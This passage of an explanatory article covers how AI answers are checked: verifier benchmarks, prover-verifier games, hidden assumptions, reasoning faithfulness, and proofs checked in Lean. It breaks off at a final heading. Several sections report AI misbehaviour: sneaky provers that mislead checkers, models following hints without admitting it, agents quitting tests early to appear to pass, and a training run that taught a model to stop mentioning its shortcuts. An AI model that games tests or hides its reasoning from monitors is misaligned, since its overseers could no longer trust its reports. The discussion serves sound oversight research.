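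Good scores on ProcessBench do not carry over to harder problems. A process reward model from the Qwen family scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify, which Pandit and colleagues built from 80 recent olympiad-level problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, so the errors occurred naturally. Mathematicians labeled all 1,860 steps and counted any step that relied on an earlier error as wrong.

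The acceptance and detection rates below come from the published averages, assuming that each checker was more accurate on correct steps than on faulty ones, which was the general pattern.

| Checker | Correct steps accepted | Faulty steps caught | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 67 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% | 41 |
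| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 12 |
| Qwen process reward model (72B) | 89% | 22% | 12 |

The weaker checkers failed mainly by accepting nearly everything. GPT-4.1 approved 98% of correct steps and 86% of faulty ones, so its approval was very weak evidence that a step was correct.

Locating an error was harder than noticing one. GPT-5's accuracy, averaged over correct and faulty solutions, was 90% for judging whether a whole solution was correct but 71% for naming the first wrong step. The 71% rose to 77% when GPT-5 had to judge every step instead of going straight to the first error. Judging every step helped the strongest checkers most.

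Pandit and colleagues also argue that checking is easier than solving, because each of the three models was right more often when judging its own steps than when writing them. But a model can get this result with little ability to check. If 60% of the steps are correct, a checker that accepts all of them is also right 60% of the time, so a model only has to do slightly better than that.

In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a more recent test, a checker gets credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if it also locates and explains the error as experts did. The best checker, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was right on 56% of invalid proofs and about 78% of valid ones (the second figure is calculated from its overall score). The model gpt-oss-120B was right on more than 95% of valid proofs but only 32% of invalid ones. Requiring a correct reason lowered average accuracy on invalid proofs by 12 points, so checkers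 had rejected about one invalid proof in eight for a wrong reason, which would mislead a user trying to repair the proof.

Checkers can do much better when they can look up evidence. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), models graded work against 2,586 criteria, most about the outcome and some about the process. The published rates imply that the work failed about 775 of them.

| Model and checking method | Failures missed | False alarms | Material read (million tokens) | Cost |
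|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron | 21 | 44 | 67 | $298 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Autorubric | 131 | 557 | 5 | $76 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Sauron | 63 | 68 | 112 | $8 |

With the Sauron method, GPT-5.6 Sol missed about 3% of the failures and wrongly flagged about 2% of the criteria that the work had met. Luna, which cost far less to run, made fewer than a fifth as many mistakes with Sauron as Sol made with Autorubric, a method in which the checker reads much less material. The amount of evidence a checker examines can therefore matter more than the choice of model. These criteria are not comparable with steps in an olympiad proof, so the results don't show that models can reliably check difficult reasoning.

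### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train the solver to write solutions that a weaker checker can judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this on school arithmetic with two OpenAI models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). The checker, or verifier, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. It had about a thousandth of the solver's training compute.

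The solver, or prover, then practiced two roles. It earned rewards for convincing the checker with right solutions in the "helpful" role and with wrong solutions in the "sneaky" role. In the version that worked best, any solution less convincing than the average for its batch received a penalty of −1. A more convincing solution earned a reward equal to its margin over the average if its answer suited the role, and a penalty of the same size if it did not. The checker's next round of training included the sneaky solutions, so the same trick stopped working and the solver had to find another.

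One problem asks for the age of Shawna's father. Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and the father is five times as old as Shawna, so the answer is 45. An early sneaky solution claims that 5 × 9 = 36. A later one wrongly makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya, then correctly calculates 5 × 15 = 75. Rechecking the multiplication would reveal only the mistake in the early solution.

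Seventy-five people then judged solutions from the helpful solver and from models without this training, with 45 seconds for each solution. They made 15,983 judgements. About half of the solutions were right, so people could not raise their accuracy by accepting more of them. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), training a model only for right answers nearly doubled the errors people made when judging its solutions. People judged solutions from the model with prover-verifier training about as well as those from the original model.

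The training improved problem-solving only half as much as rewarding correct answers alone did. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that models solved about 60% of problems with this training, compared with 80% when only correctness was rewarded.

The time limit may have exaggerated the benefit for readers. The model trained only for right answers began solving each problem in several ways, so people may have run out of time before they finished reading its long solutions. There is also little evidence on how people handle deliberately misleading solutions. In a pilot with ten people, their accuracy fell as the sneaky solver improved, but everyone saw the rounds in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results.

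Kim and Lee avoid most of the loss in accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One learns to solve problems, and the other, the translator, rewrites each solution in a checkable form while keeping the answer. In their test, the solver answered 57.0% of arithmetic problems correctly and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained to do both jobs. They used small, old models and did not test the rewritten solutions on people. The translator also has to preserve only the answer, so its steps may not be the ones the solver relied on.

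### What a checker's verdict tells the user

The value of a verdict depends on how often the solver is right as well as on how good the checker is. If r is the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the checker accepts and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

chance that an accepted answer is right = r·a / (r·a + (1 − r)·b)

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the solver is right 90% of the time, an accepted answer has a 99% chance of being right, but a rejected answer still has a 50% chance, so it is worth rechecking rather than discarding. If the solver is right only 30% of the time, the chances fall to 79% for an accepted answer and 5% for a rejected one.

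Real verdicts on very hard questions are less informative. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro checked GPT-5.5's answers to 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. GPT-5.5 got 46% right. About half of its answers were placed in a high-confidence group, and 59% of those were right, compared with 31% of the rest. These figures imply that the high-confidence group contained about 67% of the right answers and 39% of the wrong ones, a discrimination of 28 points.

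The check worked best in mathematics, where 77% of the high-confidence answers and 28% of the others were right. In engineering, the high-confidence answers were right less often than the others (31% and 56%), though with only 25 questions this could be chance. Across all subjects, a user who accepted every high-confidence answer would be wrong four times in ten. The verdict is therefore more useful for deciding which answers to check first than which to accept. Users also didn't see the verdicts in this study, and they might check less carefully once a second model has approved an answer.

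Checks are less valuable when the checker and the solver make the same mistakes. In the example with a 90% accurate solver, about 1% of accepted answers are wrong. If half of the solver's mistakes come from a false belief that the checker shares, and the checker accepts all of those, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises to about 6%, even though the checker catches the other mistakes as often as before.

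Asking the same checker several times and taking a majority vote would not remove shared mistakes, because voting corrects only errors that vary between attempts. Pandit and colleagues took up to 16 quick judgements from a small model and found that voting barely improved the result. Letting the model think for longer raised its balanced score on steps from 60 to 71. The researchers attribute this to a checker needing time to work through the steps in order, but the model repeating the same mistakes could also explain why voting helped so little.

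It is less clear whether models are worse at finding their own errors than other models' errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to find. Kirchner and colleagues found that a checker as large as the solver did not become harder to fool over successive rounds. They suspect that a solver can more easily predict the mistakes of a checker similar to itself.

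A checker can also miss the same gaps as its user, in which case its approval adds confidence but not much protection against errors. In Hard2Verify, one model approved a proof that established a claim at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. That gap resembles the missing premises that people overlooked most often in *Critical or Compliant?*.

A checker from a different developer may help, but it could still have learned the same false claim from similar training data. A safer approach is to give the checker something the solver did not use, such as a source document or the result of running the code. For a formal proof, a proof assistant can check the steps instead.

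## Tests of whether the assumptions and steps shown are the real ones

A system may list two assumptions when it made five, or show a calculation that played no part in producing its answer. Readers usually can't tell this from the text. Researchers check whether a list of assumptions is complete by comparing it with the choices the system actually made. They test whether the reasoning shown produced the answer by changing something and seeing whether the answer and the explanation change with it.

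### Assumptions hidden in code

Code is a good place to test whether a list of assumptions is complete, because the program contains all the model's choices. In *AssumptionMiner*, Wu (2026) defines an assumption as implicit if the request doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it holds, and some other choice would also satisfy the request but change the program's behavior on at least one input. The last condition excludes trivial choices, such as variable names.

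Wu's main example is a request for a login system that checks a user's credentials and returns a session token. The request leaves at least five choices open. A typical program scrambles passwords with MD5, which is too weak for this purpose, and issues tokens that never expire. It keeps sessions only in memory, raises a bare error after three failed attempts and searches its records one by one. Testing whether the right password works would not reveal any of these choices.

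The benchmark has 180 programming tasks with 676 assumptions, or nearly four per task. Models read each request and the finished code, then listed the assumptions. Wu scored the lists with F1, which combines precision (the share of listed assumptions that match a reference list) and recall (the share of the reference list that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

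Suppose the reference list has four assumptions and a model lists five, three of which match. Precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4 and F1 is about 0.67. Listing every conceivable assumption would lower precision, and listing only the most obvious one would lower recall.

Wu combined the lists of two open models, and the combined list scored 0.66 when a match had to name the same decision as the reference list. This was the best score among models that had no part in writing the reference list. The score was 0.82 when a match only had to be the same kind of decision, such as how to handle errors. The two models listed 689 assumptions in total, so the stricter score implies about 450 matches. They therefore missed about a third of the reference list, and a user would not have known which assumptions were missing.

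GPT-4o had written the reference list itself but still scored only 0.81, which suggests that one model can give noticeably different lists for the same program. Some of the difference may come from the software that matched the descriptions, which agreed with human judgement on 24 of 30 sample pairs.

Recall could be even lower if measured against every assumption in the code. Two developers checked the reference lists for 30 tasks and accepted nearly every entry, but that doesn't show what the lists left out. The scores also provide little evidence about dangerous choices such as MD5, because only five of the 676 assumptions concerned security.

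AssumptionMiner also links each assumption to the lines of code that carry it out. If a user replaces MD5 with a stronger method, the system rewrites only those lines. On the 109 links that people had verified, the best version found roughly the right lines 64% of the time. If a link is wrong, the program could keep using MD5 after the user's change.

In a preliminary test on 30 tasks, a model scored 0.59 when asked which decisions the finished code contained and 0.37 when asked what it would want to clarify before coding. Questions asked before coding may therefore miss choices that a list made afterwards would include.

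### Research questions with missing details

A research report doesn't record every choice behind it, so researchers need another way to know what the system had to guess. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, deliberately removed details from research questions. To make the gaps realistic, they studied 176 questions that three junior researchers had asked vaguely and then rewritten. The rewrites added limits on the topic (such as a period or a group of patients), precise terms, or preferences about the answer.

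They then gave full and vague questions to three AI agents that search for sources and write reports. The table shows the results for their largest question set, with all three kinds of detail removed wherever a question contained them. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well each report answered the full question.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Did neither | Score, full question | Score, vague question |
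|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 0.84 | 0.33 |

The agents usually answered as if nothing were missing. They stated assumptions more often on another question set, but in only 18% to 51% of runs.

For the two agents that cite sources, the citations supported the claims about as often with vague questions as with full ones, so checking the citations would not reveal the problem. One full question asked about using an inhaled drug to control bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question didn't mention tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

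For three of the four kinds of vague question, agents that stated an assumption lost more quality than agents that didn't notice the ambiguity. This doesn't show that stating assumptions makes answers worse. Wen and colleagues point out that agents may notice ambiguity mainly when the question is hardest to interpret. Warning the reader also doesn't raise the score. One vague question had "a fungus" in place of the fungus's name, and the report explained that it was covering two kinds of organism. The report scored badly, but a user with a particular species in mind would have seen at once that the agent had guessed.

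### Stated beliefs about the user

Models also make assumptions about what the user wants from the conversation. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), Cheng, Sieh and colleagues asked models to rate the user from 0 to 1 on nine points, such as whether the user was seeking reassurance or information. When a user wrote that a boyfriend had deleted all their photos, GPT-4o rated the user 0.8 for seeking validation. Such an assumption could explain sycophancy, models' tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

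To test the link with behavior, the researchers trained simple formulas, called probes, on the internal activity of two Llama models as they processed each message. The probes learned to predict the stated scores from this activity. Each probe identifies a direction in the activity, such as from "not seeking reassurance" to "seeking reassurance". The researchers then pushed the activity along these directions while the models wrote their replies. Pushing it towards "seeking reassurance" generally made the replies more validating, and pushing it towards "seeking information" made them less so.

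Unexpectedly, pushing the model towards assuming that the user wanted objectivity made its replies more evasive. The method also had only weak effects on sycophancy about facts.

The experiment shows that the internal direction affects behavior, but it does not quite show that the stated belief does. Many of the probes were trained on scores from a different model, such as Gemini, so the directions may capture something about the message that any model could describe, such as emotional wording. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and do not claim to have found a unique internal belief.

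Asking a model to state its assumptions about the user can also change its answer. Models that had to state them first sometimes gave more sycophantic replies than models that answered directly. A system that displays these assumptions may therefore behave differently from the same system without the display.

Users might still want to correct those beliefs. People judged messages that implicitly sought reassurance. When the message was for another person, 94% of their answers said the writer wanted emotional support or reassurance. That fell to 58% when the message was for an AI, and most of the other answers said the writer wanted objective information. The models' ratings were closer to what people expect from each other.

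### How faithfulness tests work

One common test of faithfulness is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favors answer B. If the model then switches its answer to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention the hint.

In another test, a researcher changes a step in the reasoning and lets the model finish from there. In the refund example, the researcher could change the number of unrefunded orders in the trace from 90 to 80. If the model calculates its answer from that line, the answer should change from $80 to $90. If the answer stays at $80, the model either didn't use the line or corrected it without showing the correction.

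Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models often followed a hint without mentioning it. Lanham and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning itself and found signs that it did not always reflect how the model reached its answer, especially in larger models. Both tests predate current reasoning models.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested models trained to reason at length before answering. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), when Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched its answer to match a hint, only about one in four of its reasoning traces mentioned using the hint. A reader of the other traces would have seen reasons for the answer but not the hint that changed it.

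The result depends on what counts as admitting the use of a hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), three models judged whether each trace relied on the hint. They had to count a trace as unfaithful if it mentioned the hint but then worked out the answer independently. That rule catches traces that mention a hint only in passing, but it would also penalize an honest trace whose independent work settled the answer. The judges received at most 4,000 characters of each trace, so they could have missed an admission in the part removed.

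Hint tests check whether a trace mentions one planted cause. If a trace leaves out the hint, its other steps may still have influenced the answer, so a 25% mention rate doesn't mean that 75% of the reasoning is fake. The rate also doesn't show how often traces leave out something important when nobody has planted a hint.

### Which steps change the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of every step without altering the text. They had a model finish its solution 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, then compared how often it reached its original answer:

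effect of a step = chance of the original answer after the step − chance before it

In one geometry problem, the model twice paused to look for a mistake, in similar words. The first pause had no effect, but the second led it to a wrong sign in a point's position and raised the chance of its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

The researchers called a step consequential if it changed the chance by more than 10 points. In the main tests of how well software could find these steps, fewer than one step in 50 was consequential. Models that read the solutions had trouble identifying them, even after training for the task. Of the steps that the better-trained models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in solutions that ended in a wrong answer, compared with only 8% to 16% in solutions that ended in a right answer. People might do better, but the researchers did not test them.

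The method also adds to hint tests by measuring whether a hint changes how much the reasoning steps affect the answer. A small Qwen model judged 100 moral dilemmas, with or without a remark favoring one side. With the remark, its agreement with that side rose from 37% to 95%, and the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. The model then usually reached the same verdict whichever way its reasoning continued.

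A step can be necessary and still have no measured effect on the answer. If a model always divides 7,200 by 90 and gets $80, the chance of $80 is 100% both before and after the division. A reader checking the answer still needs to see the division. Du and colleagues make the same point with an example from logic.

This weakens one of their conclusions. When they turned on the model's longer reasoning mode, the share of responses likely to be right from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that these problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". But they estimated each response's chance of being right by letting the model write out the rest of its reasoning, so the result may only mean that the longer reasoning reliably leads to the right answer.

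### Clear to readers, useful to models

The reasoning that helps a model most may not be the easiest to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning about when events overlapped in time. Three of them became most accurate after training on full traces from the model DeepSeek R1.

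The researchers then showed the same kinds of reasoning to 100 people, and 25 rated each kind. On a five-point scale, people gave the R1 traces 3.46 for ease of following and 4.65 for mental demand. They gave better ratings, 4.84 and 2.31, to short reasoning that a program had assembled by picking out the relevant facts. But training on this clearer reasoning improved the models least.

The study also measured "faithfulness", defined as reasoning that had no major gaps and agreed with the facts given. It didn't test whether the reasoning had produced the answer. The program-written reasoning received the highest rating (4.86) for helping people understand why the model reached its conclusion, although it was not a record of a model's thinking. Palod and colleagues found the same problem with arguments that a second model had written afterwards.

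Bhambri and colleagues recommend writing separate explanations for users instead of showing them raw traces. These explanations could make answers easier to check, but they would need their own test of faithfulness before anyone used them to understand the model.

### How training can hide the reasons

Even an incomplete reasoning trace can contain useful evidence. Naru News describes OpenAI research from 2025 in which a monitor looked for cases where an AI quit tests early to appear to have passed. The monitor caught 60% of the cases from the AI's actions alone and 95% when it could also read the reasoning.

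Training can remove such evidence. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a reward without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

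The 61% refers to how often certain words appeared, so it overstates the fall in the number of shortcuts mentioned. If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start would become 126 at the end. The number mentioned would fall only from 89 to 80, while the number unmentioned would rise from 11 to 46. Someone who judged by the word counts would think the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though it had grown.

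This was one small run, separate from the training of any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. A developer who trains a model's reasoning to look acceptable to users could unintentionally cause the same problem.

Traces may also become less informative as models improve. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models with better initial training could do more reasoning without writing it down. Later training could also make models better at controlling what they wrote. The researchers treat both as imperfect signs that models will become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

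Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe rewarding a model for the mutual information between its reasoning and its output, which measures how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. This training made monitoring easier in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer in models without that problem.

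But a high score on this measure would not by itself establish faithfulness, because reasoning can predict an answer without being the reason for it. For example, a trace consisting only of "I will answer $80" predicts the answer perfectly but doesn't explain why the model chose it.

### Checking an answer and understanding a model

Fok and Weld point out that unfaithful reasoning can still prove an answer right. This is a valid objection to all these tests when the reader can verify every step and every premise.

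It doesn't help when the reader wants to know something about the model.

| What the reader wants to know | What would help answer it | Do the steps have to be faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this answer right? | A derivation the reader can check in full | No |
| Did the calculation use the stated assumption? | The calculation itself | Yes |
| Did something improper influence the answer? | The same question with that influence removed | Yes, if the reader relies on the explanation |
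| Will the model be right next time? | Its record on similar questions, and tests of what changes its answers | Yes, if the reader predicts from the explanation |

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's address, but its explanation cites a low income. A low income may be enough for rejection under the bank's rules, so the decision could pass a check. The explanation would still mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether addresses affect decisions. To find out, the auditor could change the address, keep everything else the same and run the model again.

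The reply is also weaker when readers check only some of the steps. If a model follows a wrong hint and writes an argument for the wrong answer, that argument must contain a false premise or a bad step, but a reader who checks only a few lines can easily miss it. And for many questions, such as the moral dilemmas, there are plausible arguments for either side, so a plausible argument doesn't show which answer is right.

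Faithful reasoning may contain many mistakes. If a model wrongly gives $72 as the average order, a record of exactly how it got that figure would help a developer find the error, but the figure would still be wrong. Developers may therefore need to keep the original trace to study the model and give users a shorter derivation to check.

### Computing the answer from the displayed step

Some systems avoid part of the faithfulness problem by making the displayed step do the work. The model writes a short program, ordinary software runs it, and the system reports the result. For the shop, the main line might be

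average order = money from unrefunded orders / number of unrefunded orders

The software divides 7,200 by 90 and returns $80. The user can be sure this calculation produced the answer because the software ran the line shown on the screen.

This holds only if the user sees the same code that the software ran and the system copies the result directly. If the model retypes the result in a written summary, it can get the number wrong. The program also has to do the calculation. A program that just prints "80" would accurately show where the number came from but wouldn't help the user check it.

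Comments and labels don't affect a program's calculation, so a program with the note "refunds excluded" can still return the faulty $72. The user has to compare the note with the code that runs.

Users can also apply the researchers' test by changing an assumption and running the program again. If a switch to include refunded orders has no effect on the shop's average, the program isn't using that setting. But a change in the result doesn't prove that the program handles refunds correctly. With refunds included, both the correct program and the faulty one return $90. A test on a case with a known answer would expose the fault.

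Running a program doesn't explain why the model wrote it that way. For example, a login system's code shows exactly how it stores passwords, but not why the model chose MD5. If a model labels each review and a program counts the positive ones, the count follows from the labels, but the reader still has to check the labels against the reviews.

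## Cases in which software checked every step

Running a program shows how one answer came from one set of data, while a formal proof can cover every possible input, and software can check each of its steps. In 2026, AI systems wrote such proofs that were too long for anyone to read, which changed what people had to check themselves.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant such as Lean needs a statement in a formal language, definitions of its terms, and a proof. Suppose the statement is that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "even" means equal to 2k for some whole number k. If the two numbers are 2a and 2b, then 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), so a + b is the whole number that the definition requires. A small program called the kernel accepts this proof because each step follows from a definition or a rule of arithmetic. If the proof used a × b instead of a + b, the kernel would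 reject it.

The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whoever wrote it, so fluent writing can't get a bad proof accepted. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the aim as removing expertise and persuasion from the process. The reader has to trust the kernel but not the model that wrote the proof.

When software checks every step, the length of a proof matters little to the reader. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days to write a Lean proof with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. But the theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. A reader has to check the formal version of this line, the definitions it uses, and any unproved assumptions, which Lean can list.

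### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list, and a model supplies one with a proof that its output is always in order. The proof would be correct even if the program always returned an empty list, which has no items out of order, but that program would be useless. The table uses the list 3, 1, 3 to show what else the developer has to require.

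| What the proof establishes about the output | A wrong output that it still allows |
|---|---|
| It is in order | An empty list |
| It is in order and has only items from the input | An empty list |
| It is in order and has every value in the input, and no others | 1, 3 |
| It is in order and has each value as often as the input does | None |

Experts can miss gaps in a specification. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", although a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

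Software found the gap by changing correct outputs and testing whether the specification rejected the changed versions. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct result is 2, 3. The specification still accepts the result if the 3 is deleted, so it must be missing a requirement. This method needs examples with known answers, and Lahiri points out that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right.

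One of the article's own examples has a similar gap. It gives a two-line condition for removing every number that appears more than once, so that 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 3, 4. The condition would also accept 4, 3, 1, 1 as a result, because it doesn't limit the order of the numbers or how often each one appears.

### Mathematical results that people accepted before studying the proofs

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a version in Lean. The conjecture concerns problems such as dividing the points of a network into two groups with as many connections as possible between them. It implies that, for many such problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast way to do it.

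A day later, *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that people were "pretty sure" of the proof but that apparently nobody yet understood almost any of the 372. The post quotes messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", with citations that were often irrelevant. She could tell that the proof relied on a strange new code (a way of encoding information) built recursively. She asked OpenAI's model Astra what one component guaranteed, and it pieced the answer together from claims throughout the paper. Lean had checked the formal proof but not Astra's account of it, so she had to judge that account as she would any other model's explanation.

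These were first impressions, and Moshkovitz has probably learned more since, but they show that a valid proof can be very hard for an expert to learn from.

Someone also has to check that each formal statement matches the original problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed these matches. It put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%, or about 156 of the 372, while Quanta Magazine puts it at about a third. By then, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs. OpenAI warns, in notes quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." Lean proofs therefore help readers decide which results to trust, even if they don't know how reliable the model is overall.

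The second case concerns polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The Hirsch conjecture held that getting from one corner of a polytope to another along its edges never takes more steps than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube, for example, has six faces and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three steps apart. Francisco Santos disproved the conjecture in 2010 with a polytope that needs about 5% more steps than that limit. Allamigeon, Canu and Strub confirmed a counterexample in *A Formal Disproof of the Hirsch Conjecture* (2023) by using the proof assistant Coq to compute its corners, its edges and the most steps needed between any two corners.

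That left a weaker version, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, under which the number of steps is at most some polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions. OpenAI released a disproof on November 24, 2026, also with a Lean version. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts admits not having looked at the proof but writes, "I see they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim."

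Huiberts could still explain what the result means. The simplex method, a standard way of solving planning problems, moves from corner to corner of a polytope. The disproof rules out a guarantee that the method's textbook form is always fast. This matters less in practice, because real versions of the method use tricks that the textbook form leaves out, and because the smallest polytope in the proof has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions. Huiberts got that figure from an AI system, so it may be less reliable than the theorem. If it is roughly right, no computer could list this polytope's corners the way Allamigeon and colleagues listed those of the earlier one.

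Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, also accepted the result within days. Kalai had led an open online collaboration on the problem in 2010. According to the post, the mathematician Jesús De Loera was planning an online seminar to study the new results. Software checked this result before people had a disproof to study, whereas the disproof of the original conjecture was available for years before software checked it.

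### A guarantee for 123 software libraries

Proofs about software raise the same question of what the statement covers. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from a Google project that looks for crashes by fuzzing, which means running small test programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Claude proved that some of these test programs could not crash, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

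The guarantee covers 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). This is narrower than a guarantee that the 123 libraries are secure. Each program is single-threaded (it does one thing at a time). Given any input under 64 MB, it will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proof applies to each program as compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, and assumes that the processor and the Linux operating system behave as the researchers modeled them.

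Within those limits, a proof covers far more inputs than testing could. There are about 10²⁴ possible inputs of just ten bytes, and trying them all at a million per second would take nearly 40 billion years. Because the proofs are about compiled code, users also don't have to trust the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the processor.

The guarantee doesn't cover larger inputs, other processors or parts of a library that the test programs never use. It also doesn't cover whether the output is right. An image library that turned every picture into a blank page could still satisfy it.

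The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), so nobody is likely to read them. People can more usefully judge whether the test programs use the functions that matter and whether the model of the computer is accurate. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing specifications, models and assumptions. They write for a company that does formal verification, so they have an interest in making this claim, but the sorting example supports it.

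Tolmach and Klaus discuss a case in which an Anthropic developer had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize one of the company's software packages. This led to 16 sets of fixes for real bugs, but they say such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct. If a model misunderstands what the code is for, it may write the same misunderstanding into the specification and then prove that the code satisfies it.

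### Checking what the user meant with examples

Many users can't read a formal specification, but they can often say whether a single example is right. Anyone who knows what sorting means would say that sorting 3, 1, 3 should not give an empty list. That answer is enough to show that the first two requirements in the sorting table are too weak.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues tested a system called TiCoder in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024). A language model writes several versions of a program and several tests, each with an input and an expected output. TiCoder runs every test on every version and picks the test that divides the versions most evenly. The user says whether the expected output is right, and TiCoder discards the versions that conflict with that answer. If two of five versions pass the test and three fail, either answer eliminates at least two.

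In the user study, 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia, each did three tasks. Each task was to find the one correct program among five. They did one task without TiCoder's questions. In another, they judged the outputs of two tests before seeing the remaining programs. In the third, they supplied the outputs themselves.

| | No questions | Judging outputs | Supplying outputs |
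|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Seconds per task | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Reported mental load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

People did significantly better when they judged outputs than when they got no questions (p = 0.001), but the evidence is weaker than that p-value indicates. The percentages correspond to roughly 13 and 6 correct results out of 15, and a simple comparison of those counts gives p ≈ 0.02. Neither the improvement from supplying outputs nor the differences in time were significant.

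Answering the questions usually left participants with three or four programs to choose from instead of five. This would raise a random guesser's score from 20% to at most 33%, so it probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The tests may also have helped people understand the task. Participants who had no tests struggled to phrase their questions about it until they thought of an example.

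People made more mistakes when they had to supply the outputs. One task was to find the smallest missing number in a list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the expected output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the test had shown it as the expected output. One such mistake makes TiCoder discard every correct program. In another task, participants did reject a wrong test that treated "Hello_world" as all lowercase.

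The study suggests that programmers can use examples to check whether a program does what its description says. It doesn't show that they can use examples to check whether a program does what they themselves want, because the researchers supplied the descriptions and decided what counted as correct. The tasks were also short. In a separate simulation with a version of GPT-4, the first suggestion was correct for 67% of the tasks in one set, and for 82% after one question was answered. The answers came from a reference program and were always correct, so real users would probably gain less.

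Examples could also help with formal mathematics. Someone unsure about the formal definitions behind the Hirsch result could try to prove in Lean that, under those definitions, the farthest-apart corners of a cube are three edges apart. If the definitions gave a different number, at least one of them would be wrong, but getting three would not prove that they work for every shape.

### Trusting a result without understanding it

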